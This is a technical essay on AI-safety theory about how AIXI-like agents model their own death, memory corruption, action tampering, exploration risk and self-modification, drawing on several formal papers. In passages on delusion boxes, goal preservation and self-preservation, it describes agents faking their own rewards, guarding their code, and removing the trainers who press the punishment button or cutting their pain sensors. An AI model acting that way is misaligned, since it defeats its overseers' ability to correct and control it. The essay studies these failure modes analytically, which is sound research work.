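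The proof depends on a value function that counts each reward as it arrives. The AIXI formula that Demski and Garrabrant give includes only programs that supply percepts up to cycle $m$, so it omits any rewards that a program produces before stopping early. The two ways of calculating value agree for ordinary probabilities but can differ for semimeasures.

The implied reward of 0 has an awkward consequence. Take an agent that knows its environment, uses a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 0.5 at every step while it lives. Life is worth 5, as in the cliff example, and death is worth 0, so the agent prefers to live. Now subtract 1 from every reward it can receive while alive. Life is worth

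$$\frac{0.5-1}{1-0.9}=-5,$$

while death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. (Martin and colleagues divide their values by the sum of the discount factors, which would turn 5 and −5 into 0.5 and −0.5 without changing the preferences.)

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward changes no decisions, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. But a semimeasure agent receives no percept after death, so there is no reward to subtract from. If the designers represented death as an explicit state and lowered its reward to −1 as well, death would be worth −10 and the agent would again prefer life, which is worth −5.

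Martin and colleagues prove the general result for agents that know their environment and have at least one action whose value isn't 0. If rewards are never negative, such an agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since a suicidal agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, but they add that such an agent would itself be dangerous. The semimeasure agent's self-preservation is shallow, since whether it avoids or seeks death can depend on whether its designers wrote its rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Cai, by contrast, protects its hardware because of what it predicts will happen to the tiles.

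### Why survivors become confident

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of death, and survival pushes the estimate down. Let $\mu$ be a risky environment with a 10% chance of death at every step. Let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be its safe twin, which scales up the probabilities of the percepts so that they sum to 1. Suppose the agent starts with 50% on each. Whatever percept it receives, $\mu$ gave that percept only 0.9 times the probability that $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ did, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of $\mu$ by 0.9:

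| Steps survived | Odds of the risky environment against its safe twin | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated chance of death at the next step | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

Only about one agent in 200 would survive 50 steps of this, but the survivor would judge itself almost perfectly safe, even though it applies probability theory correctly. Only the agent's own death would favour $\mu$ over its twin, and the agent can't learn from that.

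Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of a risky environment against its safe counterpart never rise, whatever the agent's history. They also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death, along the sequence of actions it actually takes, tends to 0 however dangerous the environment is. The second theorem assumes that the true environment is computable and that the agent uses Solomonoff's prior.

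AIXI can go on believing that some actions might kill it. Suppose that walking along a cliff path is perfectly safe and stepping off is certain death. If AIXI starts with enough weight on this environment, it will always stay on the path. Because the path carries no risk, surviving on it isn't evidence for the same environment without the danger, so AIXI still believes that a step off the edge might kill it. That belief weakens only if AIXI takes risks and survives them.

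These results partly support Bensinger. They count against the claim that AIXI can't represent the end of its experience, and in the cliff example that representation keeps the agent alive. But the safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, makes precise his complaint that some deathless hypothesis always fits the past equally well. If AIXI watched anvils crush a hundred other robots, it could come to favour both $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ over theories in which anvils are soft, but the evidence could never shift it towards $\mu$ over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, so its preference between those two would still depend on the weights it started with.

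The treatment also doesn't link death to a particular physical object. $L_\nu$ is a number that depends on a history and an action, and its definition doesn't specify what has to break for the percepts to stop. Suppose engineers move the agent overnight from an old computer to a new one. The agent will now be destroyed if an anvil falls on the new computer rather than the old one. With a bridge hypothesis, the agent could revise its belief about which computer it runs on, and its estimate of the danger would change accordingly. Without one, it needs a model that happens to contain the rule "percepts stop if the new computer breaks", and it can't check this rule directly without being destroyed. The definition also treats death as all or nothing, so an agent that has lost half its memory but still receives percepts is not dead, and $L_\nu$ doesn't reflect the damage.

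### When the environment can rewrite the agent

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) puts the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can change it. At each step, the agent outputs an action and code for the next step. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from the code the agent output. An infinitely fast device outside the environment then runs the returned code.

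The agent scores its options with a formula that allows for such changes. Leaving out the part that fixes the planning horizon, the value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w\,u(h')+v\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big],\qquad h'=hao.$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's probability for the environment's reply $o$, $u$ is its utility, $w$ is the weight it gives to that step, and $c$ is the code in the reply. Where AIXI's formula would take a maximum over next actions, this one uses $c(h')$, the action that the returned code would choose. If the environment is about to install code that repeats one useless action forever, the agent predicts that it will keep taking that action.

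Ring and Orseau also give the agent a "delusion box", a mechanism between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to replace any observation with one it prefers. The magenta filter that Hibbard warned about would be a simple example. They then compare four types of agent, first with code that nobody can touch and then with code that the environment can rewrite:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the delusion box when its code is safe | Behaviour when its code is at risk |
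|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its own reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, preferably soon | Fakes those observations if this is quicker | Depends on the goal; may look for safety before faking anything |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself predictable input | Acts much like a survival agent, but is blind while it uses the box |
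| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Doesn't use it consistently | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

All four agents therefore have some reason to protect their code. The argument is simplest for the reinforcement learner. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can only leave the agent's code alone or replace it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. While its code is intact, the agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. After the simpleton takes over, the reward is never 1 again. Since the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, the agent behaves identically to a pure survival agent, which values intact code. In this case the box can fake the reward while letting other information through, so the agent can still watch for threats.

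The prediction-seeker has a harder time. It wants to keep its code because that code can supply endless easy predictions, whereas a simpleton that let the real world through would make many errors. But to find out what threatens its code, it has to look at the world, which leads to prediction errors. The goal-seeker faces a similar conflict if it fakes its observations. It might hide, remove threats or negotiate until it is safe enough to use the box, or it might pursue its goal in the world instead.

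The knowledge-seeker gains little from faked observations, because they contain no information about the more complicated world behind the box. It needs its code to choose informative actions, but intact code doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything, so it has to do more than survive.

Caution can leave an agent with false beliefs. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores the code. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never tries action 0 again. If the action later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent won't find out.

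Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as rigorous theorems, and the exact match with the survival agent holds only for an agent that already knows its environment. The results still lend some support to Bensinger's reasoning about Cai. An agent that predicts what its altered code would do has a reason to protect its present code, even if nobody has given it a wish to survive. But an accurate self-model doesn't make an agent do its job, since the reinforcement learner uses this understanding to guard a machine that gives it fake rewards.

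The agents in this model are also only partly inside the world. The environment can rewrite their code, but it can't slow down or overheat the device that runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012) later removed this limitation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* by making the environment do the computing.

### Memories the agent can't trust

An agent whose code and body are intact can still act on false records. The magnet that wipes AIXI's record of the left-hand door causes this kind of damage. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study the problem by keeping the agent's code fixed and letting the environment rewrite its memory. At each step, the environment supplies the entire memory, which the agent treats as its true history when choosing its next action.

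An agent that follows a fixed rule without randomness has one way to detect a forged record, which is to work out what the rule would have chosen at each point. If a recorded action differs from that choice, the record is false.

Passing this test proves very little. Suppose the environment lets the agent act normally for ten steps, then deletes the five latest entries from its memory and alters the last remaining observation. Every recorded action still follows from the observations before it, so the agent finds nothing wrong. The environment can repeat this forever. The memory grows by five entries for every ten real steps, and the number of altered observations grows in proportion to the agent's age.

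A trustworthy clock would expose the missing steps, since the memory would be too short. But Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could still fool a prediction-seeking agent or a reinforcement learner infinitely often. In these environments, the agent's behaviour eventually settles into a pattern that a program can reproduce. The environment can then write two complete false histories of the right length, one in which the agent always saw 0 and one in which it always saw 1, and fill in the actions the agent would have taken in each. It can then switch the agent's memory between the two histories at every step. Encrypting the memory could help only where the agent can write to its own memory, which not all environments allow.

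The knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can produce only finitely many false histories that match the agent's policy, because the agent's actions are too hard to predict. But they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out an environment that turns a genuine history into a convincing false one by some mechanical rule, without having to predict the agent.

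If the environment controls the memory, an agent may also do better by acting at random. Orseau and Ring prove this with a small example. The environment gives the agent the same blank memory at the second and third steps, records the agent's action at the second step, and from then on gives a reward of 1 only if the agent does something different. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it gets the blank memory back and earns 0 forever. With two possible actions, an agent that flips a coin earns 1 on about half the steps. AIXI is deterministic, so it would earn nothing in this environment despite its unlimited computing power.

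An agent designed with these dangers in mind would treat its memory as evidence rather than as history. It would ask how likely each possible environment was to produce the memory it now finds, without even knowing how many steps it had lived through. For an agent that only predicts and doesn't act, Orseau and Ring propose

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t=m}\gamma_t.$$

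The prior weight of environment program $q$ is $w_q$. The inner sum covers the times $t$ at which $q$ produces the memory $m$. The discounts $\gamma_t$, which add up to $\Gamma$, give more weight to earlier times. A program that always produces $m$ contributes its full prior weight. If $\gamma_t=0.9^t$, counting from step 0, a program that produces $m$ only at step 20 contributes about 1.2% of its weight. The only justification for favoring early steps is that the total must be finite.

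Once the agent acts, the calculation becomes circular. Its present memory depends on its past actions, which depended on memories it no longer has, and its best action now depends on what it will do with memories it hasn't yet received. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by giving every action sequence of the same length equal weight, whatever policy might have produced it. This makes the probability well defined but ignores what the agent knows about how it tends to choose. They suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

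They also leave open what the agent should do if the environment can change its code as well as its memory. The agent could no longer check a record of its actions by working out what it would have done, because its code at the time may have chosen differently. Acting at random creates a similar problem even when the environment can't change the code, because the agent could have taken many different actions at each point and so has no single correct action to compare with the record.

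## How an agent could learn about damage before it is destroyed

An agent could learn from milder experiences what would destroy it, if those experiences are informative enough. Hutter seems to expect they will be. Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI with him, reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter's reason is that people once believed they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. On this view, an agent that watches its own body act could likewise learn to protect it.

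One reader objected that people who believed in souls also felt pain, which gave them a strong instinct against hurting themselves. The reader suspected that early Christians had to declare suicide a sin because dying straight after baptism looked like a quick way into heaven. If so, a false belief about the self did create a danger, and pain or the ban on suicide kept most people safe without a better self-model.

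### Training by pain

Engineers could give AIXI something like pain. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests lowering AIXI's reward a little as it starts to lift an anvil above its head, and raising its reward as it backs away from a volcano's rim. AIXI would then avoid things that destroy it without having a concept of destruction. Xia also expects AIXI to generalize. If approaching each of eight deadly things has caused pain, a good predictor should predict pain from approaching a ninth.

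Bensinger objects that some dangers give no warning before it is too late. Trainers can keep a robot away from cliffs by punishing it whenever it goes near one, but that won't work for a robot whose job is to rescue mountain climbers. It would have to learn exactly which movements near an edge are fatal, and the trainers can't demonstrate those safely.

He also argues that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. A commenter replied that AIXI should prefer the rule "don't damage your body" because it is shorter than a list of fire, lava, acid and sharks with an exception for anvils. This is reasonable for dangers that resemble the training examples. But if a person chose every punishment, "avoid what the trainers dislike" fits the examples equally well, and the two rules differ on dangers the trainers overlooked.

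Small, temporary punishments also don't teach an agent about permanent loss. AIXI could lose a little reward near cliffs many times and still jump off one to see whether there is a large reward at the bottom, as in the earlier cliff example.

Finally, AIXI may notice that its trainers' hands move towards the punishment button just before each punishment. It could correctly infer that without the hands there would be no punishment, and remove them. It could then walk along the cliff edge without losing any reward.

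Automatic sensors would avoid some of these problems. Wyeth pointed out that anyone who builds AIXI has to specify its reward mechanism anyway, and could wire sensors in its body to lower the reward when they detect strain or heat. The engineers wouldn't have to explain to AIXI what its body is, because the signals would work before AIXI understood them. No trainer would be involved either, although an agent that cared only about reward would still gain by cutting the sensor's wire.

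Another critic asked whether people avoid dropping anvils on their own heads because they understand themselves or because it hurts. The critic observed that people who can't feel pain do cause themselves comparable injuries. Some poke themselves in the eye to see how others react, and go blind. Others jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic and has to be amputated. Anyone who argues that good reasoning would solve the anvil problem without pain, because people solve it, must first show that people don't rely on pain.

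Wyeth answered that neither he nor Hutter was making that claim. He thought that pain signals would be wise and that without them engineers would have to protect AIXI until it knew enough to protect itself. But he expected that a sufficiently intelligent agent would avoid such injuries even without pain, if it cared only about its goal.

The critic's examples also weaken Bensinger's argument from the fact that people don't drop anvils on their heads. People who can't feel pain presumably know as well as anyone that they have bodies, so pain may explain much of the caution he attributes to self-understanding.

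### Actions the agent did not choose

An agent can learn from pain that something is bad for it, but not that its decisions depend on a machine. Surgeons can show that people's decisions depend on the brain by stimulating it with electrodes and changing what the patient does. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn from such an experiment that its own decisions depend on a machine, then found that they had been using slightly different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

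AIXI is a policy $\pi$ with the highest value in $\xi$, its mixture of all the environments it considers, weighted by simplicity. This definition determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after other histories, which an electrode can produce. Wyeth and Hutter note that the usual formula for the best action need not constrain the policy off-policy, meaning after actions the policy would not have taken.

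The usual extension of AIXI takes the recorded actions as given, updates on the percepts that followed, and plans the best actions from there. Wyeth compares this to a video game in which AIXI watches a clumsy friend play and then takes over the controller. AIXI learns how the game responds to the friend's bad moves, but doesn't treat them as evidence that anything is wrong with the controller. Similarly, if an electrode makes AIXI's body do something foolish, AIXI treats the action as if it had chosen it. Under this extension, AIXI can't recognise action corruption, in which the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose.

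Wyeth's alternative has AIXI work out what it would have done. Suppose AIXI breaks ties between equally good actions in a fixed way, so that its policy $\pi$ is deterministic. Given the percepts $e_1,e_2,\dots$, it can recompute its intended actions one at a time:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

The off-policy version then acts on the recomputed history and ignores the recorded actions:

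$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1})=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}).$$

Orseau and Ring used the same recomputation to detect forged memories. Here it keeps the agent's choices separate from what its body did, so AIXI treats any difference between them as a fact about the world. The recomputation multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps so far.

AIXI can ignore the recorded actions and still see what its body did if its percepts include an image of each action, for example from a camera pointed at its arm. Wyeth suspects that human memory works similarly. People remember hearing their own words and seeing their hands move, and they may reconstruct the decisions behind these actions afterwards. He says this argument is far from rigorous.

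### The equivalence theorem

Let $f$ be the rule by which tampering turns an intended action $a_t$ into an executed action $a'_t$, and let $h'_t=a'_1e_1\dots a'_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ be the history of what was really done and perceived before step $t$. The corrupted policy $f\circ\pi$ gives the probability of each executed action by adding up the ways in which it could come about:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid h'_t)=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid h'_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h'_t).$$

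The same tampering can instead be counted as part of the environment. If $\mu$ is the original environment, the extended environment $\mu_f$ takes in the intended actions, corrupts them according to $f$, and passes the results to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid h'_i,a_i).$$

The double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment takes as given, and $1{:}t$ means "from step 1 to step $t$". Wyeth's theorem is that

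$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}e_{1:t})=\mu_f^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}e_{1:t}),$$

where $\mu^{\pi}$ denotes the probabilities that result when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$. In words, an off-policy AIXI whose actions someone corrupts is exactly as likely to receive any given series of percepts as an ordinary AIXI whose actions nobody corrupts, living in a world where the corruption is one of the rules. Since rewards are part of the percepts, the two agents also have the same expected reward.

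The off-policy agent ignores the executed actions, so at step $i$ it intends $a^*_i$ with certainty. The corrupted policy's sum therefore reduces to the single term $f(a'_i\mid h'_i,a^*_i)$. Multiplying these terms together with $\mu$'s probability for the percepts, then summing over the executed actions, gives the formula for $\mu_f$ with $a^*$ as the intended actions. This proof works for any deterministic policy, not just AIXI's.

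Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that the off-policy AIXI handles computable corruption optimally. The corruption has to be computable so that $\mu_f$ is one of the environments AIXI considers. However, the theorem shows only that the agent does as well as AIXI would in $\mu_f$. AIXI would not know at first that it was in $\mu_f$, and might never learn the best policy there.

### A worked example

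Suppose an agent can choose R, which pays a reward of 1, or L, which pays 0. Left alone, it learns to choose R and earns 1 at every step. An engineer then flips its action with probability 0.3. Its expected reward from choosing R falls to

$$0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7,$$

while choosing L would now earn 0.3 on average. R is still the better choice, so both versions of AIXI go on choosing it, but they explain the missing reward differently. In ten steps with three flips, they would draw these conclusions:

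| | Usual extension | Off-policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the history it uses | Seven R, three L | Ten R |
| Rewards received | 1 after every R, 0 after every L | Seven 1s and three 0s |
| Simple explanation | R always pays 1 and L always pays 0 | Choosing R pays 1 about 70% of the time |
| Reward it expects from choosing R again | About 1 | About 0.7 |

The usual extension gives the agent correct estimates of the rewards for R and L, but it leads the agent to expect a reward of about 1 from choosing R when the average is 0.7. The error matters if, during a pause in the tampering, the engineer offers to shield the agent's wiring in exchange for 0.1 of its reward per step. The off-policy version accepts because it expects 0.9 with the shield and 0.7 without it. The usual extension expects no benefit from the shield, so it declines.

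So far the off-policy agent knows only that choosing R sometimes fails, which might mean that R is rewarded at random. An image of each executed action lets it distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that under one hypothesis the action in the image determines the reward, and under the other R is rewarded at random whatever the image shows. Both predict how often the image will show L. But the first also predicts all ten rewards with certainty, while the second gives the observed rewards a probability of $0.7^7\times0.3^3\approx0.0022$. Ten steps therefore shift the odds by a factor of about 450 towards the hypothesis that something is changing the agent's actions before they take effect. If the changes happen only while an electrode is switched on, the agent can also identify the cause.

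### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth thinks that experiences like this could teach AIXI to avoid anvils. He imagines that before giving AIXI powerful motors, its engineers let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its brain in ways that do no lasting damage. It could then reason roughly as follows:

1. When engineers interfere with a certain machine, the body's actions differ from the intended ones, and rewards suffer.
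2. The differences depend on what the engineers do to the machine, and follow the same physical laws as everything else.
3. Under those laws, crushing the machine would corrupt every later action, and might mean a reward of 0 forever.
4. It is therefore better not to drop an anvil on the machine.

The theorem shows that the off-policy agent can treat corruption as part of its environment, but it doesn't prove that the agent will reach these conclusions. The second step relies on Solomonoff induction giving more weight to shorter programs. Once AIXI has a program for the physics of the world, a description of the tampering that reuses that physics should take few extra bits. The third step extrapolates from small, reversible interference to total destruction. Wyeth finds both steps plausible but doesn't calculate program lengths for either. He also assumes that somebody has physically built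 a very good approximation of AIXI.

He considers one way AIXI could take the lesson too far. The physics of AIXI's brain determines what its body does even when nobody interferes, so AIXI might conclude that its choices never matter and that it is only a passive observer. He expects it to avoid this mistake because predicting its undisturbed actions from physics would be very difficult, while recomputing its own choices predicts them perfectly. AIXI would then believe that its choices control its body exactly when they do.

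Under this proposal, an agent can learn more than it could from survival alone. Martin and colleagues showed that survival is never evidence for a risky environment over an otherwise identical safe one. Harmless tampering is evidence for programs in which interfering with the machine changes the agent's actions over programs in which it doesn't, and the agent is still there to learn from it. But two programs could make the same predictions about every electrode and different predictions about the anvil. The choice between them would again depend on their lengths, though a program that exempts anvils from the physics of electrodes would probably be longer.

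The off-policy AIXI treats its brain as equipment that can distort its choices before they take effect, but never literally believes that the choices depend on its brain. If Wyeth's informal steps hold, this would be enough for the agent to avoid anvils, which would count against the claim that an agent must see itself as a physical thing to protect its hardware. It would count less against Bensinger's broader claim that robust agents need accurate beliefs about their physical underpinnings, because the agent would still need an accurate idea of which machine matters and how interference with it affects the body.

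In the theorem, corruption occurs only after the policy has chosen an action. In a real machine, a magnet could erase the stored percepts or disrupt the recomputation, leaving the machine unable to work out what it would have chosen. An outside observer could describe the result as another corrupted action, but the damaged machine might have no way to notice it.

A real implementation would only approximate AIXI's best actions. If it were upgraded with more computing power, it might come to see its earlier, cruder choices as corrupted, and could then value computing power as a way to reduce corruption. Wyeth couldn't prove this, because the approximations might be unstable as they improve. He accepted a reader's suggestion that an agent may find it harder to understand an increase in its own intelligence than a decrease.

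### Why a correct self-model does not make exploration safe

An agent that had learned all this about its hardware would still have to find out what in the world could damage it. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They study agents that are guaranteed to learn to act well in every computable environment. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$, the gap between the best achievable value and its own value disappears with probability 1:

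$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best policy from that point on. This standard is quite weak, since an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing as well as possible from there.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". If rewards range from 0 to 1, the assumption is that no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would mean almost perfect reward from then on. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues chose this word because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose every means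 of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it often stands next to the anvil's rope and has cut ropes like this one only three times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the fourth cut, then gives a reward of 1 forever. If the agent never makes a fourth cut, it can't tell the two environments apart, and in the second one it would keep missing out on almost perfect future rewards, which would break its guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of cuts, so the agent must keep cutting ropes as long as it has the opportunity. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

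A correct self-model can't prevent this while the agent keeps its guarantee. The agent may be almost certain that the anvil would crush its processor, but the guarantee requires good performance in every computable environment, including the very unlikely ones where the anvil leads to paradise. The argument covers any agent that chooses actions, observes rewards and can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that come close to the best value only on average over time.

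One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never be sure. Not trying was sensible, but it meant giving up any guarantee of eventually acting optimally.

AIXI has no such guarantee, and may stop exploring when it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. In one simplified example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but the agent starts with a 50% probability that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying action 1 at the first step and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 again at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the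 action will always give 0, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46. It then does better to stay with action 0, even though action 1 might later give a reward of 1.

### A prior that stops the agent from exploring

An agent that can stop exploring may stop too early. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI's starting weights can make it follow almost any rule and never test an alternative. These weights depend on program length, which depends on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. In sequence prediction, the choice of machine changes the total number of errors only by a bounded amount. Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI, whose actions determine what it observes.

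Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as staying in a corner of the laboratory, and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where every reward is 0 forever. They then define a new mixture,

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

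where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This still gives some weight to every environment that the original mixture did, so it still counts as universal.

While the agent obeys $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts with the same probabilities, so nothing it sees can change its belief in hell. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that belief stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99%. Leaving the corner is then worth at most

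$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\approx0.0099,$$

even if it would lead to perfect reward in the remaining 1% of cases. As long as staying is worth more than 0.01, AIXI stays. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because fear of hell keeps the agent loyal to an arbitrary policy.

Punishment may not make the agent try something new. The forum post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* describes an AIXI that only prints "I am stupid", because its prior predicts hell if it does anything else. If its trainers give it 0 reward for long enough, the value it expects from printing the sentence may fall below $\varepsilon$, and it will then risk another action. But if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an occasional reward caused by a cosmic ray could keep the expected value high enough for the agent to keep printing the sentence.

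A dogmatic prior would protect the agent against anvils if the chosen policy happened to be a careful one. But the construction works for any computable policy whose expected reward under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, which could include one that cuts the anvil's rope. The prior could also make the agent avoid the harmless experiments from which Wyeth hopes it will learn about its hardware.

Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind such priors as unnatural, and nobody would build one in quite this form by accident. It is harder to rule them out by a general principle, because there is no accepted definition of a natural universal machine. The bias also adds little to program length. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

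### Letting a mentor explore

Engineers can add exploration to AIXI so that it escapes its prior's biases, but too much exploration will lead the agent into danger. Cohen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a mentor explores for the agent. Their agent, Mentee, usually chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes hands control to the mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices, either about the environment or about how the mentor acts. The mentor needn't be an expert at the task, but the designers must trust it not to explore recklessly.

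If Mentee considers the mentor's policy possible and rewards in the distant future count for little, Mentee's probability of handing over control goes to 0, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. It might still generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while trying to earn reward.

They tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor or any of three agents designed for asymptotic optimality, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

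Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake might break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown dangers to avoid. Wyeth's harmless tampering would need the same kind of supervision, because engineers would have to decide which parts of the agent's brain they could safely disturb. In the grid experiment, the mentor already knew where every trap was, and no trap altered the agent's own computation.

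## What goes wrong when the agent ignores the effects of changing itself

An action can also harm an agent by leaving it less competent or giving it a different goal.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still pursues it, so changing the goal usually looks bad by the agent's present standards. For the same reason, Cai refuses the pill that would make it want white tiles. The argument assumes that the agent can foresee the effects of the change and judges them by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved formal versions of the argument and showed what happens when either assumption fails.

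### Choosing the next policy

In their model, every action has two parts:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1}).$$

The environment receives the world action $\check a_t$, such as a move in a chess game. The other part, $\pi_{t+1}$, is the policy that will choose the action at the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks its present policy again. (Strictly, the action contains only a name for a policy, such as the text of a program, because there are always more policies than actions.)

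In a second version of the model, the action selects the agent's next utility function $u_{t+1}$, and the next policy is whichever is best under that function. This version allows the same range of behaviour as the first, because for any policy there is a utility function that assigns maximum utility to following it and zero to doing anything else.

The model covers both deliberate reprogramming and accidents. A humanoid robot might plug itself into a terminal to patch its code, or a Mars rover might run into a rock and damage its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because an agent that learns from experience still follows one fixed rule for choosing actions based on its history.

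Everitt and colleagues define two ways an agent can predict what happens after it changes its own policy. In the ignorant prediction, the agent's current policy will choose every later action, even if the agent has just installed a different one. In the realistic prediction, each later action will come from the policy installed at the step before. AIXI's formula uses the ignorant prediction.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can make any change to itself at any step and knows exactly which policy or utility function it is installing. Nobody else can change it. They also assume modification independence: the percepts and the utility of a history depend only on the world actions, not on the policies or utility functions the agent selected. A robot that rewrites its planner will therefore see what it would have seen otherwise, until the new planner does something different. This assumption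 is reasonable if the agent's internals are well shielded from its surroundings. It excludes cases where a person reads the new code and reacts to it, and tasks such as the Precommitment game, in which the agent's code affects the result.

### Three value functions

Suppose the agent has history $h$, utility function $u$ and policy $\pi$. It is considering an action $a$ that would install $u'$ and $\pi'$. If $e$ is the next percept, $h'=hae$ is the new history and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, it could score the action in any of these ways:

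$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u'(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big[u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of the steps that follow, scored in the same way. The formulas differ only in which utility function scores the future and which policy the agent expects to act in it:

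| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to act | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | The present one | Wants to make its goal trivial |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | Avoids changes that would make it choose worse |

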